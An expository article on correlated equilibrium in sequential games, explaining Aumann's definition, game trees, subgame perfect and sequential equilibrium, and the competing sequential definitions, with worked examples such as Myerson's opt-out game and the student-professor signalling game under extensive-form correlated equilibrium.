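# Correlated equilibrium in sequential games: the competing definitions and the gains over Nash equilibrium

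## Aumann's correlated equilibrium and games in tree form

In a correlated equilibrium, a disinterested mediator gives each player private advice, and each player finds it best to follow that advice as long as the others follow theirs. The mediator can only advise, not punish players or move for them. Aumann introduced the idea in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (1974). Theorists agree on what it means for games in which all players choose once, at the same time.

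Many situations unfold over time, as when a firm enters a market and a rival responds, or when one bidder raises and another drops out. The mediator of such a game might give advice before play starts or along the way, and might or might not hear back from the players. There is also the question of what a player who ignored earlier advice still learns and what she should do next. Game theorists have answered these questions differently, so sequential games have several definitions of correlated equilibrium. All of them build on Aumann's original definition and on the standard description of a game as a tree.

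### The one-shot definition

A game in strategic form (called "normal form" in many computer science papers) consists of a list of players, a finite set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only her own choice. Players may randomise by using a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over actions. In a mixed Nash equilibrium, each player randomises independently and evaluates her choices by expected payoff.

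Aumann dropped the requirement that players randomize independently. The game below is one of his examples. Forges and Ray (2024) work through it in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, a review written fifty years after Aumann's paper of the same title. Player 1 picks the row, player 2 picks the column, and player 1's payoff comes first.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
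| **Top** | 6, 6 | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |
| **Middle** | 0, 0 | 4, 4 | 3, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 7, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |

This game has three Nash equilibria. In the pure one, the players choose Middle and Centre and get 4 each. In the better mixed one, player 1 plays Top with probability 2/3 and Bottom with probability 1/3, player 2 does the same with Left and Right, and each expects 14/3, or about 4.67. In the third, both players mix all three actions and each expects only 56/23, or about 2.43. In the 14/3 equilibrium the players randomise independently, so one time in nine they play Bottom and Right and both get nothing.

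A mediator now draws A, B or C with equal probability. The mediator tells player 1 only whether the draw was A, and she plays Bottom if it was and Top otherwise. The mediator tells player 2 only whether the draw was C, and he plays Right if it was and Left otherwise. The players therefore play (Bottom, Left) after A, (Top, Left) after B and (Top, Right) after C. Each has an expected payoff of (7 + 6 + 2)/3 = 5, and the collision never happens.

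Neither player can gain by departing from the plan. If player 1 knows that the draw was A, she also knows that player 2 will play Left, so Bottom gives her 7, Top 6 and Middle 0. If she knows only that the draw was not A, then B and C are equally likely, and so are Left and Right. Her expected payoff is (6 + 2)/2 = 4 from Top, (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5 from Bottom and (0 + 3)/2 = 1.5 from Middle. Player 2's position is symmetric. After C, Right gives him 7, Left 6 and Centre 0; otherwise his expected payoff is 4 from Left, 3.5 from Right and 1.5 from Centre.

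The equilibrium depends on the players knowing less than the mediator. If player 1 learned that the draw was B, she would switch to Bottom (7 instead of 6), and if she learned that it was C, she would switch to Middle (3 instead of 2). She plays Top only because she does not know which was drawn. For the same reason, a public announcement cannot replace the private messages. After a public signal the players must still play a Nash equilibrium, and since all three equilibria here give both players equal payoffs, randomizing among them cannot give either player more than 14/3.

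The general definition needs a little notation. Let $p(a)$ be the probability that the mediator picks the combination of actions $a$. Write $a_i$ for player $i$'s part of it, $a_{-i}$ for everyone else's, and $u_i(a)$ for player $i$'s payoff. The mediator draws $a$ from $p$ and privately recommends $a_i$ to each player $i$. The distribution $p$ is a correlated equilibrium if obedience, meaning doing as the mediator recommends, is each player's best response to the obedience of the others. That comes to one inequality for every player $i$, every recommendation $a_i$ and every alternative $b_i$:

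$$\sum_{a_{-i}} u_i(a)\,p(a)\;\ge\;\sum_{a_{-i}} u_i(b_i,a_{-i})\,p(a)$$

Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, proves that the inequalities characterize correlated equilibrium by dividing both sides by the total probability of the recommendation $a_i$, which turns them into conditional expected payoffs. The left side becomes what the player expects from obeying, and the right side what she expects from playing $b_i$ while everyone else obeys. Her recommendation is therefore also evidence about what the others will do. In the example, if player 1 is told to play Top and considers Bottom instead, the inequality before division is 6/3 + 2/3 ≥ 7/3 + 0.

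A mediator can arrange only what the players are willing to obey. In the same 1987 paper, Aumann considers a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 6 while the other player gets 0. Tossing a coin to decide who defects would give each player 3 on average. But defecting beats cooperating whatever the other player does, so a player told to cooperate would refuse. In any game, players will likewise refuse to take an action if some other action is better for them whatever the others do.

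### Why recommendations are enough

In the 1974 version, players observe signals of any kind, such as being told "A" or "not A", and decide how to respond. In the 1987 version, they receive only recommendations. The two versions allow exactly the same distributions over actions, so a mediator cannot achieve more by giving the players more information. Game theorists call this result the canonical representation.

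A mediator can replace every message with a recommended action without losing any equilibrium outcome. Suppose some system of signals supports an equilibrium. The mediator can run that system privately and tell each player only the action her signal would have led her to take. A player who is told "Top" knows only that her signal was one of those that lead to Top. If switching to Bottom raised her payoff on average across those signals, it would raise her expected payoff after at least one of them, and the original arrangement would not have been an equilibrium.

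Aumann credits a conversation with Lloyd Shapley for making the equivalence clear to him, and Forges and Ray note that Moulin and Vial had described it in 1978 as already known and easy to check. The equivalence covers only outcomes, and Bach and Perea pointed out in 2020 that the two versions can differ in what players believe when they choose and in which actions are optimal given those beliefs.

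### The shape of the set of equilibria

In the canonical representation, every obedience inequality is linear in the unknown probabilities because payoffs are fixed numbers. The 3-by-3 game has nine unknowns and twelve obedience inequalities, because each of the two players has three possible recommendations and two alternatives to each. The probabilities must also be non-negative and sum to one. Each linear inequality keeps only the points on one side of a flat boundary, so the distributions that satisfy all the constraints form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and corners.

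Convexity means that any weighted average of two correlated equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium. This need not hold for Nash equilibria, because independent randomisation makes $p(a)$ a product of the players' separate probabilities, and the average of two products is usually not a product.

Because the constraints are linear, finding the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff is a linear program, a standard optimisation problem. Aumann's 1987 paper contains a smaller version of the example, a game of "chicken" with only Top, Bottom, Left and Right. Its Nash equilibria pay (2, 7), (7, 2) and (14/3, 14/3), and the same mediator still gets the players (5, 5), which no average of those three can reach. A formula that Forges and Ray give for chicken games raises this to the maximum of 5.25 each, with the mediator recommending (Top, Left) half the time and (Top, Right) and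 (Bottom, Left) a quarter of the time each. A player who hears "Top" then expects 14/3 from either obeying or switching to Bottom, so recommending (Top, Left) more often would give a player reason to switch.

Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, one in which a player's recommendation tells her nothing new about the others' choices. A correlated equilibrium therefore exists in every finite game, and Hart and Schmeidler (1989) and Nau and McCardle (1990) found elementary proofs of this that use only linear duality. (A looser concept, the coarse correlated equilibrium, asks players to commit to the mediator's plan before they see their recommendations. It adds the obedience inequalities together over a player's recommendations, and so rules out less.)

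### Correlation without a mediator

None of this requires a mediator. The main theorem of Aumann's 1987 paper derives correlated equilibrium from little more than rationality. In its model, each possible state of the world specifies everything that anyone might be uncertain about, including what every player does. The players start with the same probabilities over these states and learn different things, and each then takes the action with the highest expected payoff given what she knows. The distribution of actions, as seen by an outside observer, is then a correlated equilibrium. Conversely, every correlated equilibrium arises in this way.

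The assumption open to dispute is that the players share the same starting probabilities, called a common prior. Aumann gives a zero-sum game (one player's gain is the other's loss) in which players with different priors can each expect to win 3. He concludes that without a common prior the theory rules out very little.

There is some evidence that people behave as the definition requires when a mediator exists. In an experiment with the game of chicken by Duffy and Feltovich (2010), which Forges and Ray describe, subjects followed about 75% of recommendations when the mediator's plan was a correlated equilibrium and 53% when it was not, which is close to the 50% expected if they chose between the two actions at random.

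### Games written as trees

An extensive-form game specifies who moves when and who knows what, which a payoff table leaves out. In a small market-entry game, for example, chance first gives a potential entrant high or low costs, each with probability 1/2. The entrant learns its costs and either enters or stays out, which ends the game. If it enters, the incumbent sees the entry but not the costs, and either fights or accommodates.

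This game can be drawn as a tree whose branches are moves and whose endpoints carry payoffs. Chance moves with fixed probabilities and receives no payoff. An information set is a set of decision points that the player who moves there cannot tell apart. The entrant has two information sets, one for each cost level, each with a single decision point. The incumbent has one information set with two decision points, one after entry by a high-cost firm and one after entry by a low-cost firm. The same moves must be available at every point in an information set, because otherwise the player could use the available moves to tell the points apart.

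A strategy in a tree specifies a move at each of the player's information sets. The entrant has four strategies: always enter, never enter, enter only with low costs, and enter only with high costs. The incumbent has two. With the entrant's strategies as rows, the incumbent's as columns, and each cell showing the payoffs averaged over the chance move, the tree becomes a 4-by-2 game in strategic form, and everything above applies to it. Such tables grow quickly, since a player with ten information sets and two moves at each has 1,024 strategies.

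Players can randomise in a tree in two ways. A player using a mixed strategy draws a complete plan by lottery before the game starts. A player using a behaviour strategy holds an independent lottery at each information set when she reaches it. The player with ten information sets needs 1,023 probabilities to describe a mixed strategy (the 1,024th follows from the rest) and only ten to describe a behaviour strategy.

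Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that nothing is lost by using the shorter description if the player has perfect recall. Every mixed strategy then has an equivalent behaviour strategy, one that reaches each point of the tree with the same probability whatever the other players do. Foo and Schipper (2026), in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness*, point out that Kuhn also proved the converse, omitted from most textbooks, that a game has perfect recall if every mixed strategy has such an equivalent.

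Perfect recall means that players never forget what they once knew or did. Cao and Dang (2025), in *A Characterization of Sequential Equilibrium through ε-Perfect γ-Sequential Equilibrium*, state this as a condition that one can check on a game tree. All paths to a given information set of a player must pass through the same earlier information sets of hers, in the same order, and she must have made the same move at each.

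Either kind of strategy can be converted mechanically into the other. When a mixed strategy is converted into a behaviour strategy, the probability of a move at an information set is the total weight of the plans that allow play to reach that set and choose that move, divided by the total weight of all plans that allow play to reach it. If the divisor is zero, any probabilities will do. In the other direction, the probability of a complete plan is the product of the behaviour probabilities of all its moves.

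An entrant who tosses a coin to choose between "always enter" and "never enter" is as likely to enter at each cost level as one who tosses a coin after learning its costs. The first entrant's plans for the two cost levels always match, but it has only one cost level each time the game is played, so the match is never visible in play.

The equivalence between mixed and behaviour strategies can fail when a player forgets her own earlier moves. Suppose a player moves twice, left or right each time, and cannot remember her first move when she makes the second. A mixed strategy can put probability 1/2 on "left both times" and 1/2 on "right both times", so that her moves always agree. No behaviour strategy can produce this distribution, because it must randomise her second move independently of her first.

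### Threats and beliefs

A Nash equilibrium of a tree is a Nash equilibrium of its strategic form, so it can rest on a threat that would be irrational to carry out. In the entry game, let the entrant get 0 if it stays out, 1 if it enters and the incumbent accommodates, and −1 if it enters and the incumbent fights. Let the incumbent get 3 if nobody enters, 1 if it accommodates and −1 if it fights. It is a Nash equilibrium for the entrant to stay out whatever its costs and for the incumbent to plan to fight. The incumbent would do better to accommodate if the entrant entered, but planning to fight does not lower its payoff because the entrant never enters. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (2023) has a starker example, in which A threatens to destroy the world unless B gives her a dollar. It is a Nash equilibrium for B to pay and A to spare the world.

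The earliest remedy was Reinhard Selten's subgame perfect equilibrium, from 1965. A subgame is a part of the tree that starts at a single decision point and contains everything after it, without splitting any information set. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, the strategies form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. This rules out A's threat, since her decision about the world begins a subgame, but it doesn't rule out the incumbent's. The incumbent's information set contains two decision points, so no subgame starts there, and none starts at the entrant's moves because it would split that set. In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975), Selten conceded that he had used the word "perfect" prematurely. His replacement relies on trembles, which are mistakes whose probability shrinks to zero.

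Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, took a related approach that makes beliefs explicit. A sequential equilibrium consists of a behaviour strategy for each player and a belief at every information set, which assigns a probability to each decision point in the set. The strategies must be sequentially rational, meaning that at every information set, reached or not, the player's strategy from there on is optimal given her belief and the other players' strategies. In the entry game, fighting gives the incumbent a payoff of −1 and accommodating gives it 1, whatever it believes about the entrant's costs, so the threat to fight is not sequentially rational.

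The beliefs must also be consistent with the strategies. For example, suppose the incumbent's payoff from fighting a high-cost entrant is now 2, with the other payoffs unchanged. If the incumbent assigns probability $\mu$ to the entrant having high costs, its expected payoff from fighting is $2\mu - (1-\mu) = 3\mu - 1$, which exceeds the 1 it gets from accommodating only when $\mu$ is greater than 2/3. If the entrant always enters, Bayes' rule gives $\mu = 1/2$, so the incumbent accommodates and entering is optimal for the entrant.

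But if the entrant always stays out, entry has probability zero and Bayes' rule does not determine $\mu$. Kreps and Ramey (1987) explain in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality* that consistent beliefs in such cases are limits. We take strategies that give every move a positive probability, compute the beliefs by Bayes' rule, and let the strategies converge to the equilibrium ones. If the high-cost entrant enters by mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ and the low-cost entrant with probability $\varepsilon^2$, then $\mu = \varepsilon/(\varepsilon + \varepsilon^2) = 1/(1+\varepsilon)$, which tends to 1 as $\varepsilon$ tends to 0. The incumbent would then fight, and staying out is also a sequential equilibrium. If we swap the two probabilities, $\mu$ tends to 0 and the incumbent would accommodate.

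Consistency therefore permits any belief in this small game. It is more demanding in larger games, because a single sequence of trembles has to generate every player's beliefs at every information set. Few people seem to like it, and Cao and Dang collect the complaints. Osborne and Rubinstein found it a "rather opaque technical assumption", and Kreps later remarked that a lot of bodies are buried in the definition. Kreps and Wilson had themselves left open how consistency should be defined.

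## Why the one-shot definition does not fit sequential play

A game's payoff table is enough to determine its Nash equilibria. The subgame perfect and sequential refinements also require the game tree, but only to eliminate some of those equilibria.

Correlated equilibrium can work the same way. The mediator draws a complete strategy for each player and announces it privately before play starts, and Aumann's inequalities apply to the payoff table. This is the strategic-form correlated equilibrium. But Forges and Ray point out that Aumann's model leaves other possibilities open in a sequential game, where players could also receive signals gradually as they play. The payoff table does not include such signals. A small game from a 1986 paper by Roger Myerson shows how much they can matter.

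### Myerson's opt-out game

Player 1 first chooses "out" or "in". Out ends the game and pays each player 3. If player 1 enters, she then chooses Top or Bottom while player 2 chooses Left or Right, with these payoffs:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |
| **Bottom** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

This second stage is a "battle of the sexes", a game in which both players want to coordinate but prefer different ways of doing so. On its own, it has two pure Nash equilibria, (Bottom, Left) and (Top, Right), and one mixed equilibrium. In the mixed equilibrium, player 1 plays Top with probability 2/9, player 2 plays Left with probability 2/9, and each has an expected payoff of only 14/9 (about 1.56).

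In the whole game player 1 has four strategies, but the two that begin with Out have the same result whatever player 2 does. Merging such duplicates gives the reduced strategic form:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Out** | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| **In, then Top** | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |
| **In, then Bottom** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the mediator announces whole strategies at the start. "In, then Top" gives player 1 at most 2, while Out gives her 3 for certain, so she would refuse to follow that recommendation and no strategic-form correlated equilibrium can include it. The remaining cells give player 2 3, 2 or 0, so his expected payoff cannot exceed 3.

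The other obedience inequalities also prevent the mediator from combining "In, then Bottom" with Right, because player 2 would switch to Left on hearing Right. Switching leaves his payoff unchanged if player 1 stays out and raises it by 2 if she enters. Play therefore ends either with Out, with payoffs (3, 3), or with Bottom and Left, with payoffs (7, 2). If the second outcome has probability $q$, the expected payoffs are $(3+4q,\ 3-q)$. Both (3, 3) and (7, 2) are Nash equilibrium payoffs, so advice given entirely in advance achieves no more here than a lottery over Nash equilibria.

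Suppose instead that both players watch a fair coin toss after player 1 enters and before they make their second-stage choices. They choose Bottom and Left on heads, and Top and Right on tails. Each pair is a Nash equilibrium of the second stage, so neither player gains by deviating after the toss. Player 1 expects (7 + 2)/2 = 4.5 from entering, more than the 3 she gets by staying out, so she enters. Player 2 also expects 4.5.

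After tails, player 1 gets only 2 and would rather have stayed out, but by then she can't. If both players saw the coin before the entry decision, she would enter on heads and stay out on tails, and the expected payoffs would be (7 + 3)/2 = 5 for her and (2 + 3)/2 = 2.5 for him. A mediator who announces "In, then Top" at the start creates the same problem, because the recommendation to play Top is evidence that player 2 will play Right, and player 1 receives it while she can still stay out.

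The payoffs from the late coin toss sum to 9, as do the payoffs in the Nash outcome (7, 2), so the toss allows a different division of the best available total but does not raise it. A biased coin can give player 2 more. If heads has probability $h$, player 1 expects $2+5h$ from entering, so she is willing to enter if $h$ is at least 1/5. At exactly 1/5, the expected payoffs are (3, 6). No signals could give player 2 more than 6, because no outcome pays the two players more than 9 together and player 1 can always secure 3 by staying out. Moving the signal from before entry to after it therefore doubles the most that player 2 can get, from 3 to 6.

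### Two trees with the same table

Player 1 can plan both of her moves in advance, so the two moves can be merged into one. In the collapsed tree, she makes a single choice among "out", "in with Top" and "in with Bottom". If she enters, player 2 learns that she entered but not whether she chose Top or Bottom, and he then picks Left or Right. The strategic form of this tree is the three-row table above.

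Yet (4.5, 4.5) is no longer an equilibrium payoff. Player 1 can no longer receive a signal between entering and choosing Top, so any signal meant to lead her to Top must reach her while Out is still available. Out is better for her than Top whatever player 2 does, so she will never play Top, whatever signals are used, and player 2 can again get at most 3. Once signals can arrive during play, the set of correlated outcomes depends on the game tree as well as the payoff table.

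This conflicts with an old view in game theory that only the normal form matters for rational play. Hammond (2007), in *Beyond Normal Form Invariance*, traces this hypothesis to John von Neumann's work of 1928 and argues that people's behaviour in battle-of-the-sexes experiments seems to contradict it. In 1952 F. B. Thompson gave the view a precise basis with four ways of redrawing a game tree. One of them, "coalescing moves", merges a player's successive moves. He proved that two finite games have the same reduced strategic form if and only if some sequence of these changes turns one tree into the other. Kohlberg and Mertens later extended the result to games with chance moves and argued that such changes do not alter any strategic feature of a game.

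The opt-out game and its collapsed version are equivalent even by a stricter standard. In *Behavioral Equivalence of Extensive Game Structures*, Battigalli, Leonetti and Maccheroni (2019) require that the players' plans lead to the same endpoints, not just the same payoffs, which can coincide by accident. They prove that two trees without chance moves meet this standard exactly when one can be turned into the other by coalescing moves, reordering effectively simultaneous moves, and reversing these steps. The two trees here differ by one such step.

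Many theorists would consider this dependence on the tree a flaw in a definition. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger explain in *Reduced Normal Forms Are Not Extensive Forms* that a subgame perfect or sequential equilibrium can also appear or disappear after one of these changes, which looks like a defect if the two trees are only different "framings" of one problem. The opt-out game is different because its subgame perfect equilibria give the payoffs (3, 3) and (7, 2) in both trees. The payoff (4.5, 4.5) disappears in the collapsed tree even if threats need not be credible.

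The equivalence results compare trees that already contain everything the players observe. Adding the coin to the original tree gives player 1 a new strategy. She can enter and then play Bottom on heads and Top on tails, which gives her a payoff of 4.5 if player 2 also follows the coin. Her two moves can no longer be merged, because she sees the coin between them. A table is still enough to find the Nash equilibria, but it must be the table of the game with the coin. Constructing that table requires knowing where in the tree a signal could arrive, which the original table doesn't show.

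Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger show that a reduced table whose cells record endpoints rather than payoffs may not be the full strategic form of any tree. In their example, player 1 stops or continues, then player 2 does, then player 1 does again. Merging player 1's duplicate strategies leaves a table with three rows and two columns. Recovering the tree from this table requires a record of which strategies were merged.

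A defender of the strategic form could answer that any coin the players can see should have been in the tree from the start. Forges and Ray accept this for games whose rules must be followed exactly, such as board games. No mediator can then intervene after play begins, and the strategic-form concept is appropriate. But they add that it may be hard to stop players from privately observing outside events during a game. The choice of definition therefore depends partly on whether the tree is supposed to include everything the players could observe or only the moves, the information about those moves, and the payoffs.

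### Four questions for any definition

A definition of correlated equilibrium for sequential games has to specify which signals can be added to the tree and what players can do with them. That comes down to four questions:

- When does a player learn the advice?
- What can the mediator observe or be told?
- What does a disobedient player still learn and control?
- What do players believe and do after a deviation?

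The main definitions give these answers to the first three:

| Definition | When a player learns the advice | What the mediator learns from the players | What a disobedient player still has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse correlated equilibrium | After committing to follow it | Nothing | No advice, but a free choice of strategy |
| Strategic-form correlated equilibrium | Before play, for every move | Nothing | All her advice and all her moves |
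| Extensive-form correlated equilibrium (EFCE) | One move at a time, at each information set | Nothing | No further advice, but all her later moves |
| Agent-form correlated equilibrium (AFCE) | One move at a time, at each information set | Nothing | Further advice, but control of only one information set |
| Autonomous correlated equilibrium | At every stage | Nothing | Further advice and all her later moves |
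| Communication equilibrium | At every stage, after reporting | Whatever the players report | Further advice, later moves and later reports |

The opt-out game depends entirely on when the advice arrives, but there are other objections to announcing whole strategies. Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *On the Outcome Equivalence of Extensive-Form and Behavioral Correlated Equilibria*, give two. First, the number of strategies grows exponentially with the size of the tree, and they knew of no efficient algorithm for finding a strategic-form correlated equilibrium. Second, a player looking for a profitable deviation can use everything in her recommended strategy, including advice for situations far down the tree, and they find this hard to justify in a large game. Giving advice later has a drawback too, because somebody has to arrange its delivery during the game. *Computing Optimal Coarse Correlated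 Equilibria in Sequential Games* (2019) describes the recommendations in an EFCE as sealed envelopes, each of which a player opens only at the relevant information set.

In the opt-out game, the mediator doesn't need to know anything about play, because it can toss the coin whether or not player 1 has entered. In the market-entry game, only the entrant knows its costs, so a mediator who wants to base its advice to the incumbent on those costs has to ask the entrant, who may lie. A communication equilibrium must therefore give players a reason to report honestly as well as to follow the mediator's advice.

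The Bayes correlated equilibrium is at the opposite extreme, with a mediator who already knows the facts that the players are uncertain about. *Information design in multistage games* (Makris and Renou, 2023) extends it to games with several stages. Forges and Ray stress that it is very different from autonomous and communication equilibria, which a mediator can run without directly observing what players know or do. An all-knowing mediator is easier to understand as a stand-in for any extra information the players might have.

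**Disobedience.** Zhang and Sandholm use another battle of the sexes as an example. Player 1 first decides whether to buy an upgrade. Then both players choose event X or event Y at the same time, and player 2 does not know whether player 1 bought the upgrade. Player 1 prefers X and player 2 prefers Y. If they choose the same event, the player who prefers it gets 2 and the other gets 1, and the upgrade is worth an extra point. If they choose different events, both get 0. The mediator tosses a coin to decide which event to recommend to both players, and advises player 1 against the upgrade. If both obey, each gets 1.5 on average.

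If player 1 buys the upgrade anyway and still hears which event to attend, she gets 3 or 2 with equal probability, an average of 2.5. If the mediator stops advising her, her best guess is X, which gives her 3 half the time and nothing otherwise. She then expects 1.5 and gains nothing by disobeying, so the plan is an EFCE. It is not a *behavioral correlated equilibrium*, a related concept in which advice continues after disobedience and must still be worth following. It becomes one if the mediator always recommends X to player 1 after an upgrade, so that she learns nothing about where player 2 is going. Zhang and Sandholm prove that every EFCE can be changed in a similar way without affecting the outcomes.

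The definitions also differ in which moves a disobedient player controls. Suppose the mediator in the opt-out game recommends Out and then Top to player 1, and Left to player 2. Player 1 could enter, play Bottom and get 7 instead of 3. The plan is still an AFCE, because that definition treats her two moves as if different players made them. The one who decides on entry expects Top and Left to follow and would get 0 by entering, and the one who chooses between Top and Bottom never gets to move. AFCE thus does not cover deviations that require a player to change two of her own moves together, even though, as *Correlation in Extensive-Form Games* (2019) notes, players still receive recommendations after a defection. No other definition in the table allows this plan.

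**After a deviation.** A mediator who recommends Out in the opt-out game must also advise player 2 on what to do if player 1 enters. Right would deter her, since she could then get at most 2. But Right is optimal for player 2 only if he believes that the probability of Top is at least 2/9. He might instead expect Bottom, reasoning that player 1 has given up a safe 3 and that only Bottom could give her more. He would then ignore the advice and play Left, and player 1 would gain by entering. None of the definitions in the table specifies what he should believe. Each requires only that no player can gain by deviating from the plan as a whole (or, in an AFCE, at a single information set), and advice for a situation that never arises does not affect anyone's expected payoff.

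Myerson's *sequential communication equilibrium*, also from 1986, does restrict what happens after a deviation, by requiring sequential rationality and consistent beliefs. Those beliefs can allow for mistakes by the mediator as well as by the players. *Sequential Equilibria in Games with Communication* considers a mediator who never makes mistakes. A player who receives an unexpected message must then conclude that at least one opponent has deviated, whereas under Myerson's definition the mediator might have made a mistake. With an infallible mediator and sequentially rational players, theorists can no longer limit themselves to mediators who only collect reports and recommend actions, as they could in one-shot games.

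## Extensive-form correlated equilibrium: recommendations revealed move by move

In Myerson's opt-out game, player 2 can gain if the signal for the second stage arrives only after player 1 has entered. *Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium* (von Stengel and Forges, 2008) turns this delay into a general definition. The mediator draws a complete strategy for every player before the game starts, as in a strategic-form correlated equilibrium, but seals each recommended move in a separate envelope. A player opens an envelope only when she reaches the information set it belongs to. The definition applies to any finite game tree with perfect recall.

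Forges used the name "extensive-form correlated equilibrium" in 1986 for the autonomous correlated equilibrium, and some economists still do. In *Folk Theorems for Social Learning* (2026), for example, the equilibrium involves a device that sends players private messages, receives no reports from them and cannot react to the public history of play. The abbreviation EFCE usually refers to the 2008 concept.

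### The game with envelopes

An EFCE is a Nash equilibrium of a larger game that begins with a chance move, which draws one strategy for each player from a publicly known probability distribution $\mu$. Play then follows the original tree, except that a player who reaches an information set also learns which move her drawn strategy prescribes there. She learns nothing else about the draw and can make any move the original game allows. The distribution $\mu$ is an EFCE if no player can gain by disobeying while everyone else obeys.

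In the opt-out game, the mediator can toss its coin and fill the envelopes before play starts. Player 1's first envelope always contains In. The second-stage envelopes contain Bottom and Left after heads, and Top and Right after tails. Nobody opens these until player 1 has entered, so each player expects 4.5, as with a coin toss after entry.

To write the obedience condition as an inequality, let $s$ be a drawn combination of strategies, $s_i$ player $i$'s part of it, and $I$ one of her information sets. Let $u_i^I(s)$ be the part of her expected payoff that comes from plays passing through $I$. This is the sum, over all endpoints beyond $I$, of her payoff at each endpoint times the probability of reaching it under $s$.

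Suppose she opens the envelope at $I$, finds the move $a$, and considers switching to another plan $t_i$ from then on. Write $s_i^{I,t}$ for the strategy that follows $t_i$ at $I$ and at her later information sets, and $s_i$ everywhere else. Then $\mu$ is an EFCE if, for every $i$, $I$, $a$ and $t_i$,

$$\sum_{s:\,s_i(I)=a}\mu(s)\,u_i^I(s)\;\ge\;\sum_{s:\,s_i(I)=a}\mu(s)\,u_i^I\big(s_i^{I,t},\,s_{-i}\big)$$

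Both sums run over all the draws that put $a$ in this envelope. The player has to average over them because she cannot see what her unopened envelopes contain. She learns nothing more from the envelopes she has already opened. With perfect recall, only one sequence of her own moves leads to $I$, so if she has obeyed so far, those envelopes must have contained exactly those moves.

The inequalities are linear in $\mu$, as Aumann's are, so an average of two EFCEs is also an EFCE.

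### What a disobedient player learns and controls

The alternative plan $t_i$ can change the player's move at $I$ and all her later moves. A player who disobeys does not have to return to the mediator's plan, and she will take her first deviation into account when choosing her next moves.

She also doesn't need any more advice. Suppose the mediator recommends Out to player 1 in the opt-out game. If she obeys, she never opens her second envelope, so its contents don't matter. If she enters anyway, the contents might give her a clue about player 2's move, which could only make disobedience more attractive. The mediator therefore loses nothing by leaving that envelope empty, so it can draw reduced strategies, which specify moves only at information sets that the player's own earlier moves do not rule out. Player 2 still opens his envelope if player 1 enters against advice, because no move of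 his own has ruled out his information set.

Papers differ on whether a player who disobeys a recommendation continues to receive them. Morrill, Sarfati and colleagues (2020), in *Hindsight and Sequential Rationality of Correlated Play*, report that von Stengel intended players to receive a recommendation at every information set, whatever they had done before. Computer scientists usually assume that a player who disobeys receives no more recommendations. Hugh Zhang (2022), in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Converging to Forgiving Correlated Equilibria*, defines the concept this way, and the inequality above is based on the same assumption.

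The two versions allow the same outcomes, because the mediator can make the leftover envelopes uninformative, as in the upgrade game. The mediator can therefore prepare all the envelopes in advance, without monitoring who has obeyed.

### A student, a professor and a free signal

Von Stengel and Forges's main example is a signalling game. A student applies for a job with a professor. She is good or bad with equal probability, and only she knows which. She sends one of two signals, X or Y, which cost her nothing. The professor sees the signal but not her type, and accepts or refuses her. The student's payoff comes first:

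| | Accept | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Good student** | 4, 10 | 0, 6 |
| **Bad student** | 6, 0 | 0, 6 |

In *On the Complexity of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*, Cheval, Horn and colleagues (2025) retell it with a job applicant who sends a company an eager or a generic cover letter. Good and bad applicants both want the job, but the company wants only good ones. Its expected payoff is 5 if it accepts everyone and 6 if it refuses everyone. The choice of letter does not directly affect the payoffs, so it matters only if the company can learn something from it.

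In a strategic-form correlated equilibrium, he cannot. The mediator gives the student a complete strategy in advance, such as "X if good, Y if bad", and she can work out from it how likely the professor is to accept each signal. Whichever type she is, she wants to send the signal that is more likely to be accepted, so she will obey only if the signals recommended to the two types are equally likely to be accepted.

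The professor therefore accepts good and bad students equally often. If he accepts each with probability $r$, his expected payoff is $5r + 6(1-r) = 6 - r$. But he can guarantee 6 by ignoring the advice and refusing everyone, so $r$ must be zero. Every strategic-form correlated equilibrium of this game, and therefore every Nash equilibrium, gives the student 0 and the professor 6. The argument works for any number of signals.

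The mediator can use the envelopes to set up a kind of password. It tosses a fair coin to choose X or Y as the password and puts that signal in the good student's envelope. The professor has one envelope for each signal. The one for the password contains "accept" and the other contains "refuse". The mediator tosses a second, independent coin to choose the signal for the bad student's envelope. The student opens only the envelope for her type, and the professor opens only the one for the signal he receives.

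The good student obeys because the password gets her the job and a payoff of 4, while the other signal gets her nothing.

A bad student who finds X in her envelope learns nothing about the password, because the two coins are independent. X and Y each get her the job half the time, for an expected payoff of 3, so she has no reason to disobey.

If the professor finds "accept", he knows the student sent the password. A good student always sends it and a bad one sends it half the time, so the student is good with probability 2/3. Accepting her gives him an expected payoff of 20/3, compared with 6 from refusing. If he finds "refuse", the student must be bad, so refusing gives him 6 and accepting gives him 0.

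The plan is therefore an EFCE. The student's expected payoff is (4 + 3)/2 = 3.5 and the professor's is (10 + 3)/2 = 6.5. Their total rises from 6 to 10 because the professor now always hires the good student.

The mediator can divide this total differently by changing the probability $q$ that the bad student's envelope contains the password. The expected payoffs are $2+3q$ for the student and $8-3q$ for the professor. If $q$ were below 1/2, a bad student would do better to send the signal she was not given. If $q$ were above 2/3, the professor would do better to refuse even students who send the password. At $q = 2/3$, the payoffs are (4, 6), and the student receives the whole gain.

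### More signals

A password is harder to guess when there are more signals to choose from. Suppose there are $M$ of them. The mediator picks the password at random and independently puts a random signal in the bad student's envelope. She then gets the job with probability $1/M$, and the expected payoffs are

$$\text{student: } \tfrac12\Big(4+\tfrac{6}{M}\Big)=2+\tfrac{3}{M},\qquad \text{professor: } \tfrac12\Big(10+6\big(1-\tfrac1M\big)\Big)=8-\tfrac{3}{M}$$

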